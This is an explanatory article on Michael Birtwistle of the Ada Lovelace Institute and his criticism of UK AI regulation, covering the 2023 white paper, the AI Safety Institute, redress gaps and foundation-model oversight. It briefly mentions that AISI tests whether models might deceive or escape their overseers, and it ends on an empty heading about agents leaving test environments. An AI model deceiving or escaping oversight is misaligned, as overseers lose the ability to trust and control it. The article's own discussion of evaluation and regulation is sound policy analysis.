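# Michael Birtwistle on UK AI regulation and foundation model governance

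## Michael Birtwistle's career and the UK approach to AI regulation

Michael Birtwistle works on the law and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and data as associate director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. Since 2023 he has argued that the UK has set up ways to monitor the risks of AI without giving anyone the legal power to prevent them. He criticises the system of regulation that the government set out in March 2023, which ministers were still defending in June 2026.

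### Early career and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Birtwistle came to AI from other parts of public policy. According to his staff profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute, he worked on civil justice at the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales. At NCVO, the umbrella body for English charities, he studied the role of charities in delivering public services. He then moved to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government set up CDEI in 2018 to encourage responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors. CDEI could advise ministers but had no authority over companies. It was small but grew quickly, reporting 3 staff in 2018 and 46 in 2021, when its annual budget was £4.5 million.

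Birtwistle led CDEI's regulatory workstream and advised on how to build "responsible innovation" into the government's main publications on AI governance. The Institute does not name those publications, so it is unclear whether he worked on early versions of the policy he later criticised. The OECD's *Michael Birtwistle* page lists him as a CDEI policy adviser and a government member of its expert group on AI risk and accountability.

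### The AI Barometer

His best-documented work at CDEI is the AI Barometer, a survey of expert opinion about AI and data use in five sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. CDEI (2020) reported that it covered over 100 experts from industry, academia, civil society and government, and a separate overview in June 2020 put the number at more than 120 (CDEI, 2020).

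CDEI's staff first used policy and academic literature to list the opportunities and risks that each sector would face over the next three years. Each panellist then saw two risk statements at a time and picked the one that seemed more likely or more serious. Many such choices together produced a ranking. The panels debated the results in workshops, and CDEI did further research to check their claims. The ranking reflects informed opinion and does not measure how often any harm occurs. The research behind it predates the COVID-19 pandemic and the arrival of general-purpose chatbots.

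Biased algorithms and systems whose decisions nobody could explain were already familiar concerns, and they ranked high in almost every sector. So did the shortage of resources at regulators, which was less discussed. CDEI singled out poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of transparency as the barriers that most deserved attention, and argued that all three contributed to public distrust.

The pages on governance are the most relevant to Birtwistle's later work. Panellists said regulators had too much else to do. Financial regulators were dealing with cryptocurrencies and energy regulators with carbon targets, often on budgets that had barely grown. Regulators also struggled to compete with private firms for data scientists. Healthcare has several regulators, and it was often unclear which was formally responsible for the effects of AI. Facial recognition might not be covered by any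 regulator. In policing, more than forty police commissioners and chief constables could each take their own approach. In finance, some firms were deciding for themselves what counted as a fair algorithm.

CDEI's diagnosis was milder than Birtwistle's is now. Some panellists wanted regulators to see more data about the systems they govern, but CDEI noted that many regulators already had powers to obtain information. It named legislation and funding as possible remedies, and its examples of governance action were better coordination, common standards, and requirements for public disclosure and independent audit. The Barometer supports the claim that oversight was patchy and thinly staffed in 2020 more strongly than the claim that only new law can fix that.

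Sources differ on Birtwistle's role in writing the document. The Institute credits him with "authoring" it, while AI Summit London's conference biography, *Michael Birtwisle* [sic], describes him as a lead author of the first edition. Computer Weekly's *AI bias and privacy issues require more than clever tech* quotes his remarks at the launch, which were more about benefits than dangers: "We are unlikely to achieve the biggest benefits without overcoming the barriers." A second edition followed in December 2021, covering transport and logistics, recruitment and workforce management, and education. CDEI (2021) again reported a lack of clarity about governance in specific sectors.

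### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. It did so with partners including the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and the technology trade body techUK. The Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) retains the original mission of making data and AI work for people and society.

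The Nuffield Foundation funds the Ada Lovelace Institute and chooses its director. It appointed the current director, Gaia Marcus, after an open recruitment process, according to the Foundation's *Gaia Marcus appointed as new Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. The Institute is independent of government in the sense that ministers control neither its money nor the director's post. However, it works close to government and campaigns, so its research comes from an organisation with a declared position on what the law should be. In 2023, according to the Institute's own account of the year, its staff gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on a data protection bill, briefed MPs and peers on possible amendments, and discussed AI governance with Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary.

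The Institute doesn't say when Birtwistle joined, but he was contributing to its reports by July 2023. The latest dated evidence that he held the post is from 2025. The Institute's profile of him features a May 2025 report on biometrics law, and IAPP's *Michael Birtwistle*, a speaker page from the international association of privacy professionals, includes a talk on AI liability at its 2025 European conference. Neither page has an entry from 2026, so it is unconfirmed whether he still held the job at the end of that year.

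### The white paper of March 2023

No single body of law governs AI in the UK. People who develop or use it must follow general laws, such as those on human rights, equality and data protection, and the rules of particular fields, such as medical devices. Ministers had preferred this arrangement for years. The 2021 National AI Strategy suggested keeping it while reviewing alternatives, and a July 2022 policy paper stated the guiding idea that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

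The white paper turned that idea into a framework. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- their workings should be open, and possible to explain, to a suitable degree
- they should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee each system and answer for it
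- people should be able to contest a harmful decision and obtain redress, which means having it put right

DSIT addressed these principles to sectoral regulators, which each oversee one field. The Financial Conduct Authority would work out what fairness requires of a bank that uses AI to assess loans, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would do the same for pharmaceuticals. DSIT divided the work this way because risk depends on context. A chatbot poses little danger when it summarises a long article, but may be quite dangerous when it gives medical advice.

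The principles have no legal force. DSIT chose not to put them "on a statutory footing initially", arguing that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. A regulator could ignore them without breaking the law, and a company that ignored them would face enforcement only if it also broke an existing rule. DSIT expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would then have to consider the principles but could still use their own judgement. DSIT said it would not introduce this duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

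Besides limiting red tape, the design drew on existing regulators' knowledge of their industries and, without a statute, could be revised quickly. But DSIT also reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-cutting AI regulation was creating uncertainty and inconsistency. The white paper was meant to address those complaints, but this depended on regulators choosing to apply the same principles in compatible ways.

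To help them, DSIT proposed a set of "central functions" inside government. Officials would:

- evaluate how well the framework was working and whether regulators were applying the principles
- assess AI risks across the whole economy
- scan for new developments and for gaps in regulation
- support testbeds and sandboxes, in which innovators try out products with regulators' help
- inform businesses and the public
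- keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries

These functions mostly involve observation and support. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) points out that they would not replace the work of regulators or amount to a new AI regulator. Officials might well discover a serious risk that nobody was dealing with, but they would need a regulator with suitable powers, or an Act of Parliament, to do anything about it. Birtwistle's criticism starts from this dependence on regulators and legislation.

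The European Union took a different legal route with its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and places binding requirements on high-risk ones, such as those in healthcare. It also covers developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the drafters at first defined as those whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the UK, by contrast, held back from regulating the development of such models.

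### The AI Safety Institute

Foundation models fit poorly into the UK's sector-based approach from the start. They are large AI models trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many different products, so they don't belong to any one sector. In its white paper, the government acknowledged this difficulty but judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on such models.

The government set up a research body instead. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, at first largely to build British capabilities and encourage adoption. Within months Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had shifted its focus to safety and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable models. In November 2023, at the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley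 Park, it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state body of its kind.

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave AISI the tasks of testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research and sharing information. In these tests, or model evaluations, AISI's staff would examine whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether its safeguards could withstand determined misuse, and whether it might deceive or escape the people overseeing it. DSIT said that AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI would exchange information with companies through voluntary channels.

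A developer that wants its model tested gives AISI access, ideally before launch. AISI tests the model and reports back, and the developer decides what to do next. Leading companies have co-operated, and some have praised the results. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, as saying that AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup". AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tests leading models before their public release. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. When a peer asked for a statutory power to stop dangerous launches, the minister replied that sector-based regulators were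 best placed to know the risks in their fields.

Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that the word "security" better reflected AISI's focus on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the department. This narrowed AISI's scope, since its 2023 founding document had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things it would probably test for. That document had also named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work AISI would build on.

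Sunak's Conservative government, which published the white paper and founded AISI, lost the July 2024 election to Labour under Keir Starmer. Starmer was still prime minister when Parliament opened on 13 May 2026 (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*), but Andy Burnham had taken over by late November.

### Who wrote the Institute's case

Many of the arguments associated with Birtwistle appear in Ada Lovelace Institute publications, which usually have several contributors. The main example is *Regulating AI in the UK*, the Institute's July 2023 response to the white paper. Matt Davies, a former UK public policy lead at the Institute, wrote it, and the acknowledgements credit Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve with "substantive contributions" without specifying who contributed what. Its conclusions are best treated as the Institute's position, which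 Birtwistle helped to shape, and no single sentence in it can safely be attributed to him. Remarks he makes to journalists or at conferences are easier to attribute, although he is still speaking as one of the Institute's senior staff.

For its 2023 report, the Institute held two roundtables with participants from Google DeepMind, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Trades Union Congress and about thirty other organisations, though it took sole responsibility for the result. It also drew on a public attitudes survey it had run with the Alan Turing Institute, and on three research papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned. It paid the law firm AWO to assess what protection the law would give people in three hypothetical cases of harm, involving a shift-scheduling system at work, a mortgage application and a benefits chatbot.

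## Gaps in sector-by-sector regulation and in legal protection

In its July 2023 response to the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute set three tests for the government's five principles. The coverage test is whether someone will apply the principles in every part of the economy. The capability test is whether regulators and others have the powers and money to make them work. The urgency test is whether all this will happen before risky AI systems become part of everyday products. The first two tests concern the protection people have now, and the third mostly concerns foundation models and the date of any new law.

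### Areas with no clear regulator

The white paper relied on existing regulators, so its principles reach only as far as those regulators do. The Institute argued that the fields where the UK has historically built up oversight, such as finance and medicines, overlap only partly with the fields where AI can do serious harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed four areas where it was unclear who would apply the principles:

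- recruitment and employment, which regulators do not monitor comprehensively even within regulated industries
- public services such as education and policing, where oversight is uneven
- the work of central government departments, such as administering benefits and detecting tax fraud
- unregulated parts of the private sector, such as retail

A bank that uses AI to assess loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but no sectoral regulator has the same responsibility for a supermarket that uses AI to screen job applicants.

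Some law still applies in these areas. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, covers most uses of personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) oversees it.

### The AWO analysis

The Ada Lovelace Institute used three hypothetical cases from the law firm AWO to see how well such general laws protect people. In the mortgage case, the lender uses AI to analyse the applicant's biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour). In the benefits case, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO assumed that the government would carry out the white paper and pass its data protection bill unchanged. It asked five questions about each case, and the Institute published the ratings.

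| Question | Shift management | Biometric mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation meet legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
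| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant starts with better protection than the benefits applicant. The lender must comply with FCA rules as well as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and AWO thought these together might rule out using the tool as described. The UK GDPR probably would not rule out the DWP's chatbot. Public bodies have further guidance on AI, but it is not binding and nobody monitors whether departments follow it.

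The difference in enforcement is larger. The FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong powers, and consumer groups may also alert it to widespread problems through "super-complaints". Only the ICO could step in against the DWP, and AWO noted that the ICO's light-touch approach to public bodies arguably weakens their incentive to comply.

Both people would struggle to find out what had gone wrong. The mortgage applicant could not easily see how the algorithm had reached its result, even using the UK GDPR's transparency rights. Those rights would not require the DWP to explain an automated decision when it made one.

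If they did find out, the mortgage applicant could seek redress under FCA rules as well as general law. The benefits applicant could appeal a benefits decision or use the DWP's voluntary scheme for maladministration, but that scheme might not cover all the losses from bad advice. AWO still rated enforcement as practical in both cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service resolves complaints for free, and a benefits applicant unhappy with the DWP's scheme can go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The two cases therefore differ mainly in how likely a regulator is to prevent the harm and how fully the person can recover their losses.

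Only the worker has no practical remedy. The worker would have to bring a civil claim over a breach of the UK GDPR. An employment tribunal could help only a worker with the right employment status or a characteristic protected by equality law, such as race or disability, and it could not address a general worsening of conditions.

These ratings are one firm's legal judgement of three cases and don't show how often people suffer such harms. They support the Institute's claim about weak prevention better than its claim that people often have to go to court, since two of the three cases had a free alternative to court. AWO also found that the ICO and EHRC lacked powers, resources and information, but said they had "not always made full use of the powers they have", which new powers alone might not change. In Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*,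 AWO solicitor Alex Lawrence-Archer said that effective protection needs regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic ways to enforce those rights.

### The proposed AI ombudsman

Free ombudsman schemes made redress practical in the mortgage and chatbot cases, and the Institute proposed a similar ombudsman for AI generally. Anyone who believed an AI system had harmed them, whether as a citizen, a consumer or a worker, could go to this single office. The ombudsman would help resolve the complaint or direct the person to the right regulator. It would also tell the government and regulators what kinds of harm people were reporting.

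The Institute's argument rested partly on fairness, because the government was planning a joint advice service and a sandbox for businesses that wanted to apply the principles, but nothing similar for people seeking redress. The Institute suggested starting with a pilot, which it called a relatively modest investment. It also raised the possibility of linking the ombudsman to a "backstop regulator" that would enforce the principles where nobody else did.

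The Institute wanted the ombudsman to represent the individual, although ombudsmen usually decide impartially between two sides. It did not say whether companies would have to accept the ombudsman's decisions. A complaints service can also help only people who know that AI has affected them, which was a problem in all three of AWO's cases. To address this, the Institute proposed stronger transparency rights, including more information about individual decisions.

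### Automated decision-making

Data protection law already had one safeguard specifically for automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited organisations from making a solely automated decision about someone if it had a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing them a loan. It allowed exceptions if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rule didn't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, because the decision was then not solely automated.

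The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have lifted this prohibition for many decisions, allowing organisations to automate them if they provided safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Ministers wanted to reduce the cost of complying with data protection law.

Birtwistle gave evidence on the bill to a Commons Public Bill Committee on 10 May 2023. According to the transcript in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, he said the bill would turn "a sort of prohibition with exceptions" into permission "with some safeguards". A company facing a prohibition must work out in advance why its system qualifies for an exception, whereas a company with permission can go ahead, leaving the person affected to notice the problem and object.

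Birtwistle proposed keeping the stricter rules for all "high-risk processing", a term the bill already used. Organisations would need meaningful human involvement, explicit consent or a substantial public interest for such processing. He also wanted the ICO, rather than ministers, to define meaningful human involvement. When an MP asked whether AI might escape oversight in an overburdened system, he answered, "Yes, if regulators are not properly empowered."

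Birtwistle also called for stronger rules on biometrics. He wanted the ICO to keep a public register of private organisations that process biometric data, and the law to cover systems that sort people into categories without identifying them. Software that judges someone's mood from their voice, for example, may not need to know who they are. Neil Ross of the trade body techUK was more positive about the bill that morning. He argued that a less "tick-box" approach would let sectors, and groups such as trade unions, develop data practices that suited them.

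The Ada Lovelace Institute drafted several biometrics amendments that the Labour frontbench tabled while in opposition, but they did not pass, according to the Institute's *Law & Policy* page. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Birtwistle appeared before the committee on 24 May 2023, after a panel that included the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. The Institute says its evidence to the committee's inquiry covered privacy, biometrics and public trust.

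The bill reached the House of Lords but never became law, according to the UK Parliament record. Labour revived much of its approach to automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), which names Birtwistle as the contact, described the new bill as it stood in March 2025. It would allow most solely automated decisions if people could make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Tighter limits would remain for decisions using "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Ministers could make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

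The Institute asked Parliament to require organisations to:

- tell people before and after a decision that automation was involved
- give them a personal explanation, for example by saying what change in their data would have led to a better outcome
- respond to a challenge within a month
- ensure that the human reviewer had the competence and authority to change the decision

The explanation is particularly important to the Institute's case because existing law entitled people to general information about a system's logic, which legal analysis had found was not enough to mount a challenge. The case for human review is more mixed. The Institute cited research by Sele and Chugunova in which including a human made people more willing to accept an automated system, but acknowledged in a footnote that human involvement generally made the decisions less accurate.

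The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, but ministers had to make separate regulations to bring its rules on automated decisions into force. In October 2025, Birtwistle told MPs and peers that the Act had broadened the conditions under which organisations could automate decisions about people.

### "All eyes, no hands"

Even where a regulator is clearly responsible, it may not be able to apply the white paper's principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that regulators might have to ignore a principle that seemed to conflict with their statutory duties. The government itself had reported that some regulators feared they might "lack the statutory basis" to consider the principles. Some regulators also lack the power to demand access to an AI system's code and data, which they would need to audit it.

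The Institute recommended giving regulators a common set of AI powers. It thought the government's proposed duty to have "due regard" to the principles was too weak, since a regulator might satisfy it simply by saying it had considered them. The Institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against specific measures. It also called for much more funding for regulators, especially the ICO and EHRC.

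In February 2024 the government published its response to the white paper consultation. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024) reported that it included £10 million to improve regulators' expertise in AI. In a statement published by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) on 7 February, Birtwistle credited ministers with strengthening their approach and called AISI and the new central risk function "promising first steps". But he described the overall approach as "all eyes, no hands" because, he said, the government could watch for risks but had not given itself the powers and resources to prevent them, or even to react effectively afterwards.

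Birtwistle said the £10 million fell well short of the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that the UK spends on safety in other critical industries. He didn't name the industries or break down the figure. Seven months earlier, the Institute had put annual regulatory funding in fields such as aviation, medicines and nuclear power at "tens of millions of pounds, if not higher". Both figures could be right if he was adding several industries together. Even so, he was comparing extra funding for one purpose with whole safety budgets, so the comparison shows that the new money was small but not how much regulators need.

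Birtwistle also said that no regulator would be accountable for the effects of AI in areas such as the workplace, tax and benefits. This claim is stronger than AWO's finding. The ICO and EHRC have responsibilities in these areas, but AWO did not expect them to enforce the law reliably.

The government again defended its reliance on existing regulators. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), it contrasted this with designing "a complex new regulatory system from scratch" and said its approach had to be agile. The UK Government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* added that expert regulators were already responding to AI in their areas. DSIT pointed to support from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but approval from companies that might face regulation is weak evidence that the public is protected.

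The Institute accepted the government's view that regulators in finance and pharmaceuticals could plausibly build the principles into their existing work, and AWO's mortgage case supports this. The government's argument is much weaker for recruitment or benefits, where there is no expert regulator. The Institute complained that the government had noticed such gaps but had not said who would fill them.

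### Birtwistle's evidence in October 2025

Birtwistle made the same criticism of the Labour government on 29 October 2025, in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Asked how concerned the committee should be about the UK's position, he said that AI was regulated "but only incidentally and not well". Laws made for other purposes may cover a particular use of AI, but he said very few rules apply to developing, adapting, hosting, selling or buying it outside safety fields such as medicine. Witnesses had not had a chance to correct the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

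He again named employment, recruitment, benefits and tax as areas without regulators, and said education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. He called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory", citing its plan to cut businesses' regulatory costs by 25% and its request that regulators explain how they would support economic growth.

Birtwistle told the committee that, according to AWO's analysis, the ways of exercising data and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people". He said seeking redress was very expensive and unlikely to succeed. His account goes further than the ratings published in 2023, in which AWO considered enforcement practical in two of its three cases. He also said the analysis was about a year and a half old, but the Institute had published the ratings more than two years earlier.

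A second AWO analysis, published about a month after the hearing, supports him more strongly, though only for AI assistants such as advanced chatbots. It concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The law firm Wiggin says the analysis applied data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law to a series of scenarios. Institute staff wrote in Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* that it was difficult to find an effective route to redress in any of these four areas of law. As in 2023, the Institute worked with AWO on hypothetical cases, so the second analysis is not an independent check on the first.

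Birtwistle argued that clearer rules can also help people who want to use AI, and gave police facial recognition as an example. In the 2020 Bridges case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the judgment had set out what police must do to use the technology lawfully. Five years later, he said, the government was preparing to consult on new rules because forces had complained that the law was still too unclear.

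Lord Sewell, a member of the committee, replied that the Metropolitan Police had praised the technology's results at the carnival. Birtwistle said the Met was unusually keen, and that many other forces were more nervous in private about making decisions with serious human rights implications, which they felt should be made nationally. His account of private conversations is hard to check, but it fits the AI Barometer's 2020 finding that each police force could take its own approach. Birtwistle wanted well-resourced regulators who could give a "green light" to acceptable uses as well as stop dangerous ones.

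## Oversight of foundation models and powers for the AI Safety Institute

Even a well-funded sectoral regulator mostly deals with the organisations that use AI, such as banks, employers and police forces. It usually cannot regulate the company that trained the underlying model. Birtwistle therefore wants legal duties on the developers of foundation models as well as on the firms that use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed several ways to enforce such duties, at first partly through the AI Safety Institute and more recently through a new regulator.

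### Responsibility along the value chain

A product built on a foundation model usually depends on several companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute mapped this value chain in its July 2023 report. Some companies gather data and supply computing power, a developer trains the model, a host makes it available, another firm builds an application on it, and a person or organisation uses the result. One company may fill several of these roles.

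Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that any business can now buy software to scan CVs, often built on a large language model. If that model tends to rate women's CVs lower, every screening tool that uses it may do the same, so a woman turned down by one employer could meet the same bias at the next. Birtwistle said this kind of spread is more typical of AI than of many other technologies, and that the organisations using a biased model "will not be able to audit it" and may lack the technical understanding to try.

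He makes a stronger case about the cause of a flaw than about its effects. An employer can compare how men and women fare in its own recruitment without seeing inside the model, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The firm that adapts the model may also reduce a flaw or make it worse before passing it down the chain.

Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, said experts had told her that AI had so many layers that it was impossible to apportion responsibility. She doubted this, comparing AI to the car maker Ford, whose owners might know nothing about engineering but still profit from the cars. Birtwistle agreed that the law could build in safeguards if it gave companies a reason to adopt them. He wanted "obligations on those further up the value chain", as in aviation. He said the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already look along its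 value chain, but most other regulators cannot. He also suggested changing liability rules and using procurement rules to give companies a reason to manage risks after a product goes on sale.

Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton who gave evidence alongside him, put more weight on buyers, who can refuse a tool if its developer will not meet their requirements. That could work for a large government department, but a small employer has little influence over a global AI company.

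In September 2026 the committee took a similar view to Birtwistle's, calling for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). It had also heard from other witnesses, so the recommendation is not evidence that he influenced it.

### The recommendations of July 2023

The Institute's response to the white paper, to which Birtwistle contributed, had already set out four remedies aimed at developers.

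The Ada Lovelace Institute first suggested giving regulators powers over developers before any harm occurs. It argued that many regulators are equipped to look at technology only when someone sells or uses it. These regulators may therefore struggle to reach the company best able to fix a problem, leaving the user to deal with it.

The Institute also wanted clearer rules on who is liable when something goes wrong. Companies can settle this by contract, but the larger ones may use their bargaining power to pass the risk to smaller firms and the public. The Institute thought this would be especially bad for the UK, whose strengths in AI lie more in products and services than in training models. It wanted the law to give the firms best placed to reduce each risk an incentive to do so.

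Its third proposal was mandatory reporting. Developers would provide, for example, the results of in-house audits, details of supply chains and access to training data. The Institute wanted this to cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK, because "frontier" is hard to define and its meaning shifts as the technology improves. It suggested starting with voluntary or contractual arrangements, which the government could secure quickly, and making them compulsory later.

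Finally, companies would notify the government when they began large training runs. Officials would then have some warning that a powerful model might be coming, although they would not know what it would be able to do.

These proposals were fairly cautious. The Institute asked ministers to "explore" the new powers and "begin to introduce" the reporting rules. It did not explicitly ask for a power to block a model's release until ten months later.

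### The limits of model evaluation

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safety first?* on 17 May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, credit it to Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Birtwistle. The three drew on conversations with dozens of people working on AI evaluation and with experts on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals. They accepted that testing a model can reveal something about its capabilities, but gave three reasons why testing cannot show that a product is safe.

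Developers can game the tests. A company can train its model on the test questions or choose tests on which the model does well. This is a more serious problem for published tests than for AISI's because, according to Kore and Dhawan, AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also said existing methods were particularly poor at assessing effects on minority groups.

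The tested version of a model may differ from the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that this left bodies like AISI open to a "bait-and-switch", in which they examine one version while the developer puts another into products used by billions of people. Repeated testing would help only if the tester can obtain each new version.

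Third, safety depends on the setting. Engineers testing an aircraft engine know roughly how airlines will use it, whereas a foundation model might be used in a homework app or a benefits office. In the recruitment example, a laboratory test might detect bias in the model's ratings of sample CVs, but it could not show how many applicants an employer rejects automatically or whether a manager ever checks the results.

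Better laboratory tests would not solve this last problem. If safety depends partly on how a model is used, duties on developers cannot replace oversight of the organisations using it. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle accepted this and wanted AISI to work with sectoral regulators on testing products in particular settings, perhaps starting with AI tools that the government was piloting itself.

They also criticised the kind of access AISI received. Its staff could usually prompt a model and study its answers, but could not examine the training data. This made it hard to tell whether a model had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

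The Ada Lovelace Institute's fuller study of evaluations, published in July 2024, was more measured. IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Strait as saying that current methods "can provide useful insights" despite a lack of robust standards. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the study recommended certification schemes for independent evaluators and suggested that regulators might have powers to scrutinise models and possibly block unsafe ones.

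### Pre-market approval

In *Safety first?*, Davies, Strait and Birtwistle went further, arguing that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". They wanted AISI and sectoral regulators to have powers to:

- compel companies to provide access to their models, training data and documentation, including information on energy use and labour practices
- block the release of models or products that appear too unsafe
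- remove unsafe products from the market

A drug company must meet the regulator's standards of evidence, and the regulator can refuse to let it sell the drug. The Ada Lovelace Institute likened the voluntary system for AI to one in which drug companies set all the standards themselves and nobody could refuse approval.

The claim that testing is meaningless without such powers looks too strong. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, which gives developers a chance to fix them. A power to block a release would matter most when a developer refused to act on AISI's findings.

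The comparison with medicines also has a weakness, because a regulator approves a drug for a stated purpose and a foundation model has no single purpose. The post itself argues that tests of a model cannot establish whether products built on it are safe, so a regulator would have to make approval decisions without the evidence it needed. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle replied that approval powers would give regulators the leverage to set standards, so testing methods would improve. They may be right in the long run, but the first regulator would still have to decide on weak evidence. Approval seems easier to apply to a product with a defined use, such as a CV-screening tool, than to the model underneath it.

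Birtwistle described a lighter option to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. He said the government could give itself powers to remove products from the UK market and hold those powers in reserve, "without necessarily hitting people with it pre-market". A company could then launch a product without waiting for approval, and the authorities could act once they had evidence of harm.

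Removal also has limits, particularly for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, notes that these models are difficult to control after release. A power that applies only after launch may therefore come too late for them.

The Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and said the skills and computing power needed for AI could make regulating it more expensive. This estimate is a comparison with other regulators, not a costed plan. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, reports a budget of £66 million. The Institute suggested that fees or levies on AI companies might have to cover the cost, as they do in finance and pharmaceuticals.

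### AISI's access in 2026

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised before the Bletchley summit to let AISI test their latest models ahead of release. *Safety first?* says, based on press reports, that three of the four major developers had failed to do so by May 2024. Computer Weekly wrote that MPs on the Commons science committee were also concerned, citing reporting by Politico.

AISI's position has improved since 2024, and the complaint from that year no longer describes it accurately. The AI Security Institute says it has "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. The law firm TLT (2026) also told clients in August that AISI was giving the government early access to frontier models.

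The legal position has changed much less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI still had no power to make companies share their models, relied on their goodwill, and had seen its access "been under threat". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Birtwistle stresses the last of these problems most, and greater access does not solve it.

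The Labour government had earlier planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. But the aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, so such an Act would not necessarily have compelled anyone to co-operate.

In October 2026 ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that came closer to what the Institute wanted. It would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies were based, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). This would bring compulsory access much nearer, although a right to test a model would not in itself let officials stop its release.

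### Agents that left their test environments
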